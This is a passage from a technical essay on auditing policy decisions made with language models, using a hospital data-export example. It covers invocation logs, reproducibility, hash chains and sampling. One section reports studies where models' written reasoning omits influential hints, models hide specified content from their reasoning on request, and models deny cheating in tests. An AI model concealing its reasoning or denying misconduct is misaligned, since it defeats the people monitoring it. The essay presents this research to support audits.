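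The hospital's labels could fail in the same way. Suppose consent form 2 also contained a promise that no company would use the data, and archivist 4 overlooked it. Every rule result would still be correct for the recorded labels, and every replay would succeed. An auditor would find the mistake only by reading the consent form.

The declared purpose is even harder to verify. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) describes an auditor who works out everything a physician might do if treatment were the only purpose. If the logged actions fall outside those possibilities, the physician has broken a rule that limits use to treatment. Actions that fit don't prove that the physician obeyed, since someone with another purpose might have acted the same way. The analyst's queries could therefore reveal that the company was studying prices, but they could never prove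 that its only purpose was to study survival.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that outside sources sign facts before the software evaluates the policy. For example, an ethics board could sign its approval, and an auditor could check the signature later. Signatures make forgery harder and show who vouched for each fact, but the source can still be mistaken.

The lost objections in England show that an error can lie outside the decision record. Even a complete record for every release would have correctly shown no objection on file, and an auditor could have replayed every decision without finding anything wrong.

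## What the record of a model invocation must contain

The hospital's decision record for the analyst's request contains the line "Model call: none". The software applied only fixed rules, so an auditor can replay its decision. Suppose the hospital had used a language model for rule 3, which checks whether the study's purpose fits the label NCU (non-commercial use). The model would receive the project description and parts of the consent form, and answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". The decision record would still contain the rule's result, but the auditor couldn't derive it from the rest of the record, because it would also depend on the exact prompt, the passages the software retrieved from the consent form, the model version and the settings.

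These details belong in a model invocation record, the log entry for one call to a language model. One policy decision can involve several calls, and each needs its own record.

### What an auditor loses without each field

| Field | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Decision identifier | Which data flow the call affected |
| Provider and exact model version | Which model gave the answer |
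| System prompt | What instructions the organisation gave the model |
| Full input | What text the model received |
| Retrieved documents, with versions | Whether the model had the right policy |
| Sampling settings | How much chance entered the answer |
| Tool calls and their results | What the model looked up, and what came back |
| Raw output | What the model returned before software processed it |
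| Conversion rule | How the output became a result |
| Retries and fallbacks | Whether the software discarded other answers or switched models |

The full input is the finished text that the software sent to the model, not the template a programmer wrote. Some software cuts long documents to fit a length limit. If the third page of the project description mentioned drug prices and the software sent only the first two, an auditor could find the omission only by reading the finished text.

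Retrieval can fail in a similar way. Suppose the hospital has used two consent forms, and the software retrieves the older one, which allowed commercial research. The model may interpret that form correctly and still give the wrong answer for these patients. If the log doesn't identify the form, an auditor will probably blame the model and leave the faulty search in place. For tool calls, the log has to keep both the query and the reply, because the source data, such as an entry in a business register, may change later.

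Retries can change an outcome. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a borderline request 20% of the time, and the software calls it up to three times, stopping at the first "yes". If the calls are independent, the chance of a "yes" is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If the log keeps only the last call, the auditor will see the approval but not any refusals that came before it.

Recording a fallback to another model may matter even more. In tests by Jing and colleagues, a smaller model wrongly allowed far more requests than a larger one from the same family. If an enforcer switches to a smaller model whenever the larger one is busy, an auditor needs to know which requests the smaller one decided.

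### A model call in the hospital's log

With a model behind rule 3, the decision record would refer to call M-90671, and the log would contain this entry:

```
MODEL INVOCATION RECORD M-90671

  Decision:       D-48113, rule 3 (purpose fits NCU)
  Time:           2026-11-16 09:42:05 UTC
  Provider:       hosted service, contract C-70
  Model:          requested "reader-2"
                  answered by reader-2, release 2026-08-19
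  Settings:       temperature 0, seed 11, at most 600 tokens
  System prompt:  consent check 1.4 (full text stored)
  Input:          project description P-204, all 3 pages
                  (finished prompt stored)
  Retrieved:      consent form 2, sections 3 and 5
                  export rules 3.2, section 7
  Tool calls:     none
  Raw output:     {"fits_NCU": "unclear",
                   "reason": "The company will publish the results,
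                   but the description names no patent owner."}
  Reasoning text: summary from provider, stored
  Conversion:     parser 2.1, "unclear" = rule 3 undecided
  Attempts:       second of two; M-90670 gave no readable answer
  Fallback:       none
```

The entry gives two names for the model because "reader-2" is an alias, which the provider can point to a newer release at any time. If the hospital recorded only the alias, calls from August and November would appear to have used the same model. The failed first attempt has its own record, so an auditor can check that the software retried because the answer was unreadable and not because somebody disliked it.

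### What standard logs keep

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the monitoring data that programs produce. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a common format for recording a call to a model, although its status is still "Development". The format covers much of the list, with fields for temperature, two other sampling settings, the reason the model stopped, the model requested and the model that responded. The provider's name is less reliable. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* warns that the name is based on the information available to the monitoring software and may differ from the actual provider, because many companies offer their models through the same interface.

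The main gap is the text of the prompt and answer. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* made capturing this text optional and required an off switch, partly because prompts may contain personal data. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, still describes this content as opt-in. An organisation that keeps the default settings may therefore know which model it called and how many tokens (words or parts of words) went in and out, but have neither the prompt nor the answer. It also has to add its own fields for the consent form's version and the conversion rule.

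Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several companies through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, invocation logging is off by default. When enabled, it records the full request and response, the time, the calling account and the model. The stored request probably includes sampling settings only if the caller sent them instead of relying on defaults.

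Some details could still surprise an auditor:

- The log covers only calls through one network address, `bedrock-runtime`. If a programmer moves the hospital's enforcer to another Bedrock address, the entries simply stop.
- The model field may contain an inference profile, a named configuration that points to a model, instead of the model itself.
- Requests and responses over 100 KB go to a separate storage location. A prompt with a long policy and several attachments could exceed that, so the hospital has to set up the location in advance.
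- Bedrock fills in every field except one, an optional set of tags called `requestMetadata`. The enforcer can put "D-48113" there. Otherwise an auditor would have to match calls to decisions by time, which is guesswork if several requests arrive together.

Neither format records what the enforcer did with the answer. The component that converts the output into a result has to record this, including any retries.

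### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even with all these fields, an auditor who sends the prompt again may get different text. A language model produces text one token at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice. The text can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score.

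One reason is rounding, which can make a score depend slightly on the order of additions. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this explanation incomplete because it doesn't show why the order would change between two identical requests. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's contents affect how the processor divides up the sums. The hospital's prompt may share a batch with two others at night and with fifty at noon. The resulting differences are tiny and matter only where two tokens have almost the same score, but a single different token can change everything that follows.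 Recording the seed, the starting number for random sampling, doesn't help because the seed doesn't control the arithmetic.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a remedy, calculations that give the same result whatever the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with them, the small open model Qwen3-8B produced identical output in 1,000 runs, with a throughput loss of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later reduced the loss to about 34%.

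Making one request's output repeatable also slows other users' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a batch of ten ordinary requests produced 845 tokens a second. When one request that needed repeatable output joined them, the whole batch dropped to about 415. To avoid this, LLM-42 generates text at normal speed, then checks only the requests that must be repeatable and redoes them if necessary. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that the calculation always has the same shape, and achieves 15 to 324% more throughput than the batch-independent method.

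Caching can also change a model's answer to the same request. Servers often save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. This matters to the hospital because all its prompts begin with the same instructions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies the effect of caching by sending requests one at a time, so that the batch can't vary. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

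A customer of a hosted service normally can't see or record the batch or the cache. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server can switch on a repeatable mode and log the software version, hardware and cache setting. This mode is slower, but the hospital may get only a few difficult requests a month, so the loss of speed hardly matters. But repeatable output isn't more likely to be correct, and a small change in the wording of a request can still change the answer.

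### When the provider retires the model

Providers withdraw old models, after which nobody else can run them unless the provider has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The US rule on bulk sensitive data requires records to be kept for at least ten years, and a hospital can't count on a hosted model being available for that long. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) points out in *NovaFabric* that a hosted model's weights and routing can also change without notice while it is still available, so running a prompt again is a new experiment rather than a reproduction.

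If the provider redirects an alias to a successor model, calls continue to work and the auditor may not notice the change. If the successor returns "no" where reader-2 returned "unclear", that doesn't show that reader-2 was wrong, or that it would have returned "unclear" again.

The hospital can prepare for an open model's retirement by archiving the weights and the serving software. With a hosted model, it can rerun disputed decisions several times each before the shutdown and store the results. After the shutdown it can still examine the outputs it has kept, but it can no longer test how the model would have answered a different prompt.

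### Re-checking a stored output

An auditor can run the model again to see how stable its answer is, or re-check the stored output by applying the recorded conversion rule to the recorded text and seeing whether the recorded result follows. For call M-90671, "unclear" makes rule 3 undecided, so the re-check would expose a parser that treated "unclear" as "yes". An auditor can repeat the re-check exactly in ten years' time without access to the model. It won't show whether "unclear" was a sensible answer; to judge that, somebody has to read the project description and the consent form.

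NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for AI agents, automates this kind of check. It saves each run as a "capsule", a folder of ordinary files with the model calls, tool calls and software environment. It records what the program actually sent over the network instead of relying on what the program reports. The October 2026 version has five replay modes:

| Mode | What it does |
|---|---|
| Forensic | Opens the record for reading |
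| Semantic | Scores the recorded responses by similarity of text |
| Exact | Reports whether the environment and seeds were fixed; runs nothing |
| Mocked | Runs the program again with the recorded model responses |
| Intervention | Runs it again with chosen responses replaced (experimental) |

None of the replay modes is guaranteed to reproduce a remote model's output, despite the name "exact". Mocked replay is the most useful for the hospital because it runs the enforcer's own code on the answers the model gave at the time. It fails closed, so if a programmer has since added a second model call to the enforcer, the replay stops with an error because the capsule has no response for that call. An auditor can choose a permissive setting that continues with a warning, but some unsupported calls then go to the live provider, so the result may mix old answers with new ones.

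NovaFabric can also, optionally, seal a capsule with a digital signature, a timestamp and an entry in an append-only log. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that a signature shows that somebody had a certain key, but not who that person was, and that a timestamp from an unknown authority is only a claim. A seal also can't show that the capsule is complete. By default, the program keeps running if the recorder fails, so a run can finish with gaps in its record, though a separate file lists the events that the recorder dropped.

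The system's developer wrote this account, which includes no new experiments. An earlier evaluation predates several changes to sealing and to the replay of tool results. The software's more than 16,000 automated tests show that it does what its developer intended, but they don't show whether it helps auditors reach better findings.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

In the hospital's log, the raw output includes a reason: the company will publish the results, but the description names no patent owner. The model generates this reason as text, like the rest of its output, and it may not match what led to the answer. The same is true of the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought.

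*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as an answer the user supposedly favoured. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and in 53.9% of those where the hint appealed to the user's opinion. A project description that mentions the hospital director's support for the study could therefore sway the model without appearing in its written reasoning.

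A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a log that keeps only the answer omits many of them. These percentages are rough, since three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Other experiments are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps a second model predict how the first will answer similar questions. It compares the second model's accuracy with and without the explanation, and finds that explanations improve it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited an input so that their own answer should change, and the researchers checked whether it did. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. These findings are compatible with Young's,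 because explanations can improve predictions on average even if some leave out the factor that decided a particular case.

An auditor who still has access to the model can test a reason directly. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a system that edits a prompt, collects 30 responses and measures how often the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30, so the names had evidently misled the model. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

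In the hospital's case, the auditor could add a sentence to the prompt naming a patent owner. If the output is still "unclear" in 28 of 30 runs, the missing owner probably wasn't the cause. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many explanations that seem compelling after such tests are probably still incomplete. They also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped predict the effect of an edit. Changing the prompt and rerunning the model remains the more dependable test, which is a good reason to do it before the provider retires the model.

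Visible reasoning may also become less informative. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that let people and software monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report that gives some of the figures, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Deciding whether a project description fits a consent form is probably well within what such a model can do without visible reasoning.

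The institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The report has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Developers report the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all disclosed problems with monitoring the reasoning of their newest models, although Google DeepMind still describes its model's reasoning as legible and informative. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) predicts that OpenAI's models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable. Developers may also withhold the raw reasoning because competitors could train on it. The hospital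 may therefore get only a summary, which its log should label as a summary.

Asking the model afterwards cannot replace a record of the call. The news site The Decoder reports that when the institute asked models whether they had cheated in security tests, they didn't admit it consistently, and they described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half the cases. A model asked in 2027 about a decision from 2026 has even less information, because it doesn't remember the call and has only the text the auditor supplies.

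### What an auditor can do with an explanation

A model's explanation is useful for finding errors and can suggest what to test. If it refers to a clause that isn't in consent form 2, or misses a patent owner named on page 3, something went wrong, whether or not the stated reason caused the answer. If the explanation mentions a factor that the policy forbids, such as the analyst's nationality, the hospital should investigate, even though the mention doesn't prove that the factor changed the result.

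If no explanation mentions nationality, that isn't evidence that nationality played no part, because models' explanations often omit what influenced their answers. The hospital also shouldn't present the model's reason as the explanation that the GDPR requires for decisions under Article 22, because a plausible reason doesn't establish how the enforcer reached its answer.

The hospital can avoid much of the problem by using the model only to extract statements from the project description and applying fixed rules to those statements to reach a decision. Young mentions a similar method, in which a model translates a question into code and a program works out the answer. The hospital's model could still get a statement wrong, but an auditor can compare each statement with the description and read the rules that produced the decision.

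## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and lawful

An auditor can replay a decision or re-check a model's output only if the log still contains what the software wrote at the time. Someone at the hospital who had wrongly allowed a copy would have a reason to change "allowed" to "blocked", or to delete the entry. Entries can also disappear by accident, for example when a server crashes. A log with everything an auditor could want would also contain a lot of personal data, which the hospital has to protect.

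### How a hash chain exposes changes

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it. The decision point that Shaw tested uses this rule:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *e*ᵢ)

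Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, written in a standard format, and *h*ᵢ is its fingerprint. The sign ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end, *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, and SHA-256 is a widely used function that produces 256-bit fingerprints.

A toy version with two-digit fingerprints is easy to work out by hand. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number of rows copied, and keep the last two digits. With a starting value of 11, a log of three copies looks like this:

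| Entry | Rows copied | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 7 × 11 + 412 = 489 | 89 |
| 2 | 85 | 7 × 89 + 85 = 708 | 08 |
| 3 | 230 | 7 × 8 + 230 = 286 | 86 |

If someone changes the second entry from 85 rows to 5, the calculation gives 628, so the fingerprint should be 28, but the log still contains 08. If the forger changes 08 to 28, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches, because 7 × 28 + 230 is 426, which gives 26 instead of 86. A false entry can easily match a two-digit fingerprint, since 185 rows would also have given 08. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

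However, a forger who can write to the whole log can recalculate the rest of the chain. Changing the last two fingerprints to 28 and 26 makes the chain valid again. Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the first two form a valid chain on their own. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that a log with its end cut off looks the same as one that was always that short.

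### Checkpoints that someone else holds

The hospital can expose both kinds of forgery by regularly giving an outside party a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. If a regulator holds "3 entries, 86", neither the rewritten chain nor the shortened one will match. The hospital should sign each checkpoint with a secret key so it can't later deny sending it. A second log on the hospital's own servers wouldn't help much because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, an auditor would still have to trust the organisation that runs it.

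In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what each layer of protection adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. Fingerprints of whole batches of 100 entries exposed those too. Neither measure revealed a fork, where the operator shows different people two different versions of the log, because each version is valid in itself. Only a fingerprint published outside exposed the forks, in all ten cases.

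The researchers published theirs on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. The projected cost was $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee network. They recommend this mainly for parties that haven't agreed on anyone to trust. For parties that have, a timestamping service or a public append-only log may be cheaper and simpler. The hospital and the drug company could name such a service in their existing contract.

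A checkpoint doesn't protect entries added after it. If the hospital logs 40,000 copies a year and sends a checkpoint every night, somebody could remove up to about 110 entries before the next checkpoint. Hourly checkpoints would reduce that to about five.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues, whose framework for audits includes the integrity of evidence, grade the protection of a log on a scale:

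- Level 0: nothing reveals a change.
- Level 1, append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no fingerprints connect them.
- Level 2, hash-chained: changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3, signed: digital signatures on entries or batches let a third party check them without relying on the original system.

The scale is useful for comparing products, but a high level can be misleading. A hospital that signs its log with its own key can rewrite the log and sign it again, so a level 3 log without an outside checkpoint still depends on the hospital's honesty. The auditor also needs to get the key for checking signatures from an independent source, because a forger could sign a false log and attach a matching key.

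A signature can reveal only changes made after somebody signs the log. If the hospital signs last year's log today, the signature can't show whether somebody altered the log before today.

The strongest level does not have to be slow. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in a tool that produces signed, hash-chained records. That figure covers everything the tool does before an action, including the network round trip, a scan for risks and the policy check, so logging accounts for only part of it. In 1,000 consecutive checks, 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds.

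### An unaltered log with missing entries

Fingerprints and signatures protect only what was logged. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with software that runs an AI agent and keeps a hash-chained log of its own activity. The researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. The chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If a forbidden action could have left no trace in any record outside the operator's control, no auditor can soundly conclude that every action followed the policy. Checkpoints don't change this, because the fingerprint of an incomplete log still matches that log. The hospital therefore needs a second record that it doesn't write itself, such as the cloud provider's transfer log. If the provider lists four exports and the hospital lists three, the hospital's log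 is missing one, although the auditor may still have to find out who made it.

Crashes cause a different kind of gap, as when the database crashed and left no record of the refund. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that no background queue or cryptographic proof can remove this gap. Unless the software stores the record before it responds, some records may be lost.

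With each decision, Beshane's prototype returns a signed receipt that records whether the software had finished saving the log entry to disk. If the drug company has a receipt for an allowed copy and the hospital can't produce the matching entry, the receipt shows that the entry is missing. This works best when the requester wants missing entries to be found, because an analyst who benefited from a wrongly allowed copy has no reason to show anyone the receipt.

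### A test with 13 kinds of fault

Oathpost, the decision point that Shaw studied, follows the rule "no decision without a record". It commits each decision to a hash chain in a database before returning it. If it can't commit the decision, it returns an error instead.

Shaw tested whether the rule holds during faults. The 13 kinds of fault included crashing, freezing and slowing down the database, cutting the network connection to it, filling its storage, and killing the decision point. Other faults hit the policy engine and the store that holds counters. There were five runs for each kind of fault and five without any, 70 in total. Each run sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds, usually with the fault active from second 20 to second 40. Afterwards, a separate program compared what the requesters had been told with what was in the chain.

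Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no answer. Every decision that a requester received was in the chain exactly once. No request had two decision records, no record lacked a request, and all 70 chains passed verification.

To show that the checking program could detect a loss, Shaw repeated the database crash with a weaker setting, which lets the database confirm a record before writing it to disk. Over five runs, seven decisions that requesters had already received were missing from the log, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified because the missing entries were the newest. A hospital that changed this one setting to gain speed could lose records in the same way, and its routine chain checks would still pass.

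The main result needs some caution because losses are likely only in the few hundred milliseconds around a fault. The number of faults therefore matters more than the number of requests, and most kinds of fault occurred just five times. If a flaw lost a record in 30% of crashes, a test with five crashes would miss it about one time in six. Shaw also built both the system and the checker, did not test power failures or a dishonest operator, and assumed that every action passes through the decision point.

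### What storing first costs

On the laptop Shaw used, one customer organisation could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second while 99% of answers arrived within half a second. The rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second across five repetitions.

The limit comes mainly from the chain. Each entry needs the previous entry's fingerprint, so the software can add only one at a time. Each addition occupies the chain for about 13 milliseconds, which allows roughly 77 additions a second, however many processors are available. Each customer has a separate chain, and with four chains running together the software completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as with one.

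Waiting for the disk took only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Much of the rest was spent on communication between the decision point and its database, so moving the database further away could slow the system more than a faster disk would speed it up. Beshane's prototype, by contrast, handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting for each record to reach the disk, and about 240 when it waited.

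For the hospital, 58.5 decisions a second is more than 200,000 an hour, which is more than enough for export requests and most database queries. It would be too slow for a system that requests a separate decision for every row of a large table, which would do better to record one decision for the whole query.

### Recorded doesn't mean carried out

Because of the faults in Shaw's test, many recorded decisions reached the requester late or not at all. The chain contained 287 decisions for which the requester never got an answer, and one for which the requester got an error. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of those returned, took more than two seconds to arrive, and Oathpost's own client software would have stopped waiting by then.

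Suppose the hospital's decision point records "allow" for a copy but takes five seconds to answer, and by then the enforcement point has timed out and blocked the copy. An auditor who reads the chain as a list of data flows will wrongly conclude that the records left the hospital. The auditor can also miss a flow, because an enforcement point set to let data through when it gets no answer may have allowed one for which the chain contains no decision.

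No system can remove this uncertainty entirely, since a connection can always fail between storing a decision and delivering it. Shaw suggests two ways to reduce it. The requester could send its deadline with the request, so that the decision point refuses once the deadline has passed. The requester could also link its own note about a timeout to the decision it stopped waiting for. The hospital's auditor should rely on the outcome from the enforcement point to establish whether a copy took place.

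### When no decision can be obtained

When Oathpost fails open, it first writes a gap marker to the local disk to record that the action ran without a decision. Shaw tested both failing open and failing closed with 17,810 calls from a sample application. Some runs included a crash of the database, the decision point or the counter store. Every fail-closed call that ran had a recorded "allow", and every fail-open call left a decision record or a gap marker.

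In 65 cases, a fail-open call left both kinds of entry because the application stopped waiting before the decision point recorded its decision. An auditor who adds up the two kinds would count those calls twice.

Failing closed gives the auditor a cleaner log, but in a hospital a blocked data flow can injure someone. The hospital should therefore choose for each kind of flow:

| Data flow | If no decision can be obtained or recorded | Reason |
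|---|---|---|
| Patient table to the drug company | Block | A day's delay does little harm, and nobody can recall a copy |
| Nightly copy to the billing system | Block and try again later | Bills can wait |
| Medication list for an emergency doctor | Allow, with a gap marker | The patient may die before the system recovers |
| New allergy warning to the ward | Allow, with a gap marker | A nurse could give the wrong drug |

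A system that fails open should still run some checks. The emergency department's computers could keep a local list of doctors on duty and admitted patients, so that the usual checks on emergency requests still work. Staff should read every gap marker once the system is back. The markers need to be on a separate disk from the main log, because a full disk could otherwise stop both.

An attacker could also exploit either choice. Oathpost's decision point rejects new requests when it already has 64 in progress, which looks like a crash to the requester. If research exports failed open, an analyst could flood the decision point and then copy a table without any decision. If every flow failed closed, anyone able to fill the log's disk could stop the hospital's data flows. When Shaw tested full storage, the system kept making decisions for a few seconds until the last space was gone, then refused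 every request until somebody freed some. An early warning about low disk space is therefore a safety measure in a hospital.

Sometimes the software can't check part of the policy. When Oathpost's counter store failed, the decision point still decided requests that were set to fail open, but it recorded the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of "passed". If it had recorded them as "passed", an auditor would have believed that the software had checked those limits.

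### The log as a privacy risk

A complete log brings together information that used to be in many places, including the names and working hours of staff, the drug company's research plans and the full text of prompts. Even an entry without medical details can reveal a diagnosis through the names of the sender and recipient, for example when a psychiatric clinic requests someone's medication list.

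Nian and colleagues acknowledge that thorough records can conflict with the duty to collect as little personal data as possible, but leave open how to resolve this. The simplest step is to omit what no auditor needs. The hospital's record of the analyst's request identifies the table and its version, so it doesn't have to list the 12,000 patients. Records from a second source, such as the cloud provider, need only enough fields to match them with the hospital's.

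#### Contents apart from fingerprints

The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues keeps only a short record in the chain, with a sequence number, the time, the name of the tool and a fingerprint of the contents. It encrypts the contents and stores them elsewhere. An auditor can check the whole chain without reading anyone's data, and can later confirm that a disclosed document matches its fingerprint.

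A fingerprint doesn't hide a value that is easy to guess, as Beshane warns. If an entry contains the fingerprint of one of 12,000 possible patient numbers, a computer can calculate all 12,000 fingerprints almost instantly and find the match. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random value to the contents before calculating the fingerprint, and storing that value with the encrypted contents.

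#### Keys that can be deleted

Encryption lets the hospital disclose entries one at a time. In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry has its own key, so an auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the others. The hospital shouldn't choose the three entries, since it could pick its best decisions.

Deleting an entry's key makes its contents unreadable without breaking the chain. But in this system, the software calculates each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recreate a deleted one. Destroying the batch key would make the other entries in the batch unreadable too, unless the hospital re-encrypts them first. If the hospital expects to erase single entries, it should give each an independent random key. When it erases an entry, it also has to delete any backup copies of the key. Whether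 deleting the key counts as erasure under the GDPR is uncertain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, on the retention policy and on whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

#### Redaction

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a log that clears the encrypted contents of old entries but never deletes the entries. The chain's fingerprints cover the decision and a fingerprint of the contents, so the chain still verifies after the contents are cleared. The log records each redaction as a new entry, so an auditor can tell a scheduled deletion of contents from a suspicious one.

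This works only for data outside the chain. If the chain contains the analyst's name, removing the name breaks the chain. The hospital should write "analyst 17" in the chain and keep the list of names outside it, where the hospital can delete a line.

#### Restricted access

Some staff need to know that the log is working, but very few need to read the prompts or project descriptions in it. The hospital can let technicians check the chain without giving them keys to the contents, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens an entry. The log should also record each time someone reads it, because a curious employee could learn as much from the log as from the patient files.

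#### What the auditor loses

| Protection | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|
| Contents stored separately | If that store is lost, the chain proves that an entry existed but not what it contained |
| A key for each entry | The auditor depends on the hospital to supply keys, and a lost key means lost evidence |
| Deleted keys or redacted contents | The auditor can't replay the decision or judge whether it was right |
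| Codes instead of names | Finding out who was responsible takes another list, which may have gaps |
| Restricted access | Investigations take longer, and broad searches for patterns may be impossible |

Deletion limits the auditor most. If the hospital deletes the project description and the prompt for model call M-90671, the chain may still show that the software sent the request to a person, but nobody can check whether "unclear" was a reasonable reading of the description.

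The hospital can limit the loss by deleting in stages. It could keep full prompts only as long as the law and its own audits require, and keep the rule results and the outcome longer. An auditor should examine a sample and record the findings before the hospital deletes the prompts. The hospital also has to suspend deletion of records about any decision that a patient, requester or regulator is disputing.

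## How an auditor tests the decisions

An auditor turns the log into a judgement by answering four questions in order:

1. Is the log complete?
2. Does each decision follow from its recorded inputs?
3. Are the inputs true?
4. Is the policy right?

The auditor should first check that the log is complete, because sampling existing entries can't reveal missing ones. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, gives the example of sales that a company shipped but never recorded. To find them, an auditor should sample shipping documents instead of recorded sales. The hospital's equivalent of shipping documents is the cloud provider's transfer log. Suppose the provider lists 100,040 transfers in a month, and the hospital's log has 100,000 allowed flows that went ahead. The 40 unexplained transfers may have bypassed the enforcer, or a crash may have lost their entries. The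 auditor should match individual transfers to decisions even if the totals are equal, since a duplicate entry can offset a missing one.

For the second question, software can replay every decision that came from fixed rules, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. A mismatch points to a bug, a wrong version number or an altered entry. If a decision used a language model, the auditor re-checks the model's stored output, because a new run may give a different answer.

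Checking the inputs takes people and time. The auditor compares the labels with the consent form, the recorded destination with the provider's log, and each ethics approval with the ethics board's own register. The auditor can't rely on replay alone, since it would not have revealed the lost objections in the TPP case.

A flow can pass all three checks even though the patients never agreed to it. The auditor can count the requests that were decided by the hospital's reading of "non-commercial" and list the companies that benefited. The data access committee and an ethics board should decide what the patients consented to, preferably with patients present. The audit report should separate cases where the software broke the policy from cases where the policy was wrong, because a programmer can fix the software, but the hospital has to decide how to change the policy.

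### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the enforcer allows 100,000 data flows a month, most of them routine, and the auditor can examine only some of them closely. If a fraction *p* of the flows is wrong, the chance that one random flow is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random flows are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance:

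(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding that such a drug is harmless. For samples of more than about 30, the limit is close to 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the 3/*n* rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group. In the hospital, the important subgroup might be 2,000 sensitive flows, such as psychiatric records or copies sent abroad:

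| Flows | Sample without errors | Upper limit | Wrong flows that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% | About 100 |
| The 2,000 sensitive ones | 60 | 4.9% | About 97 |
| The 2,000 sensitive ones | 600 | 0.5% | About 10 |

A random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 sensitive flows, which is why the second row is so much worse than the first. The audit could find nothing wrong while nearly one sensitive flow in 20 was a mistake. Sampling 600 of them brings the limit down tenfold. (The formula is slightly pessimistic here, because 600 is a large part of 2,000. The exact limit is eight wrong flows.)

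If the auditor finds one error among the 3,000, the best estimate is about 33 wrong flows in the month, and the upper limit rises from 100 to about 160.

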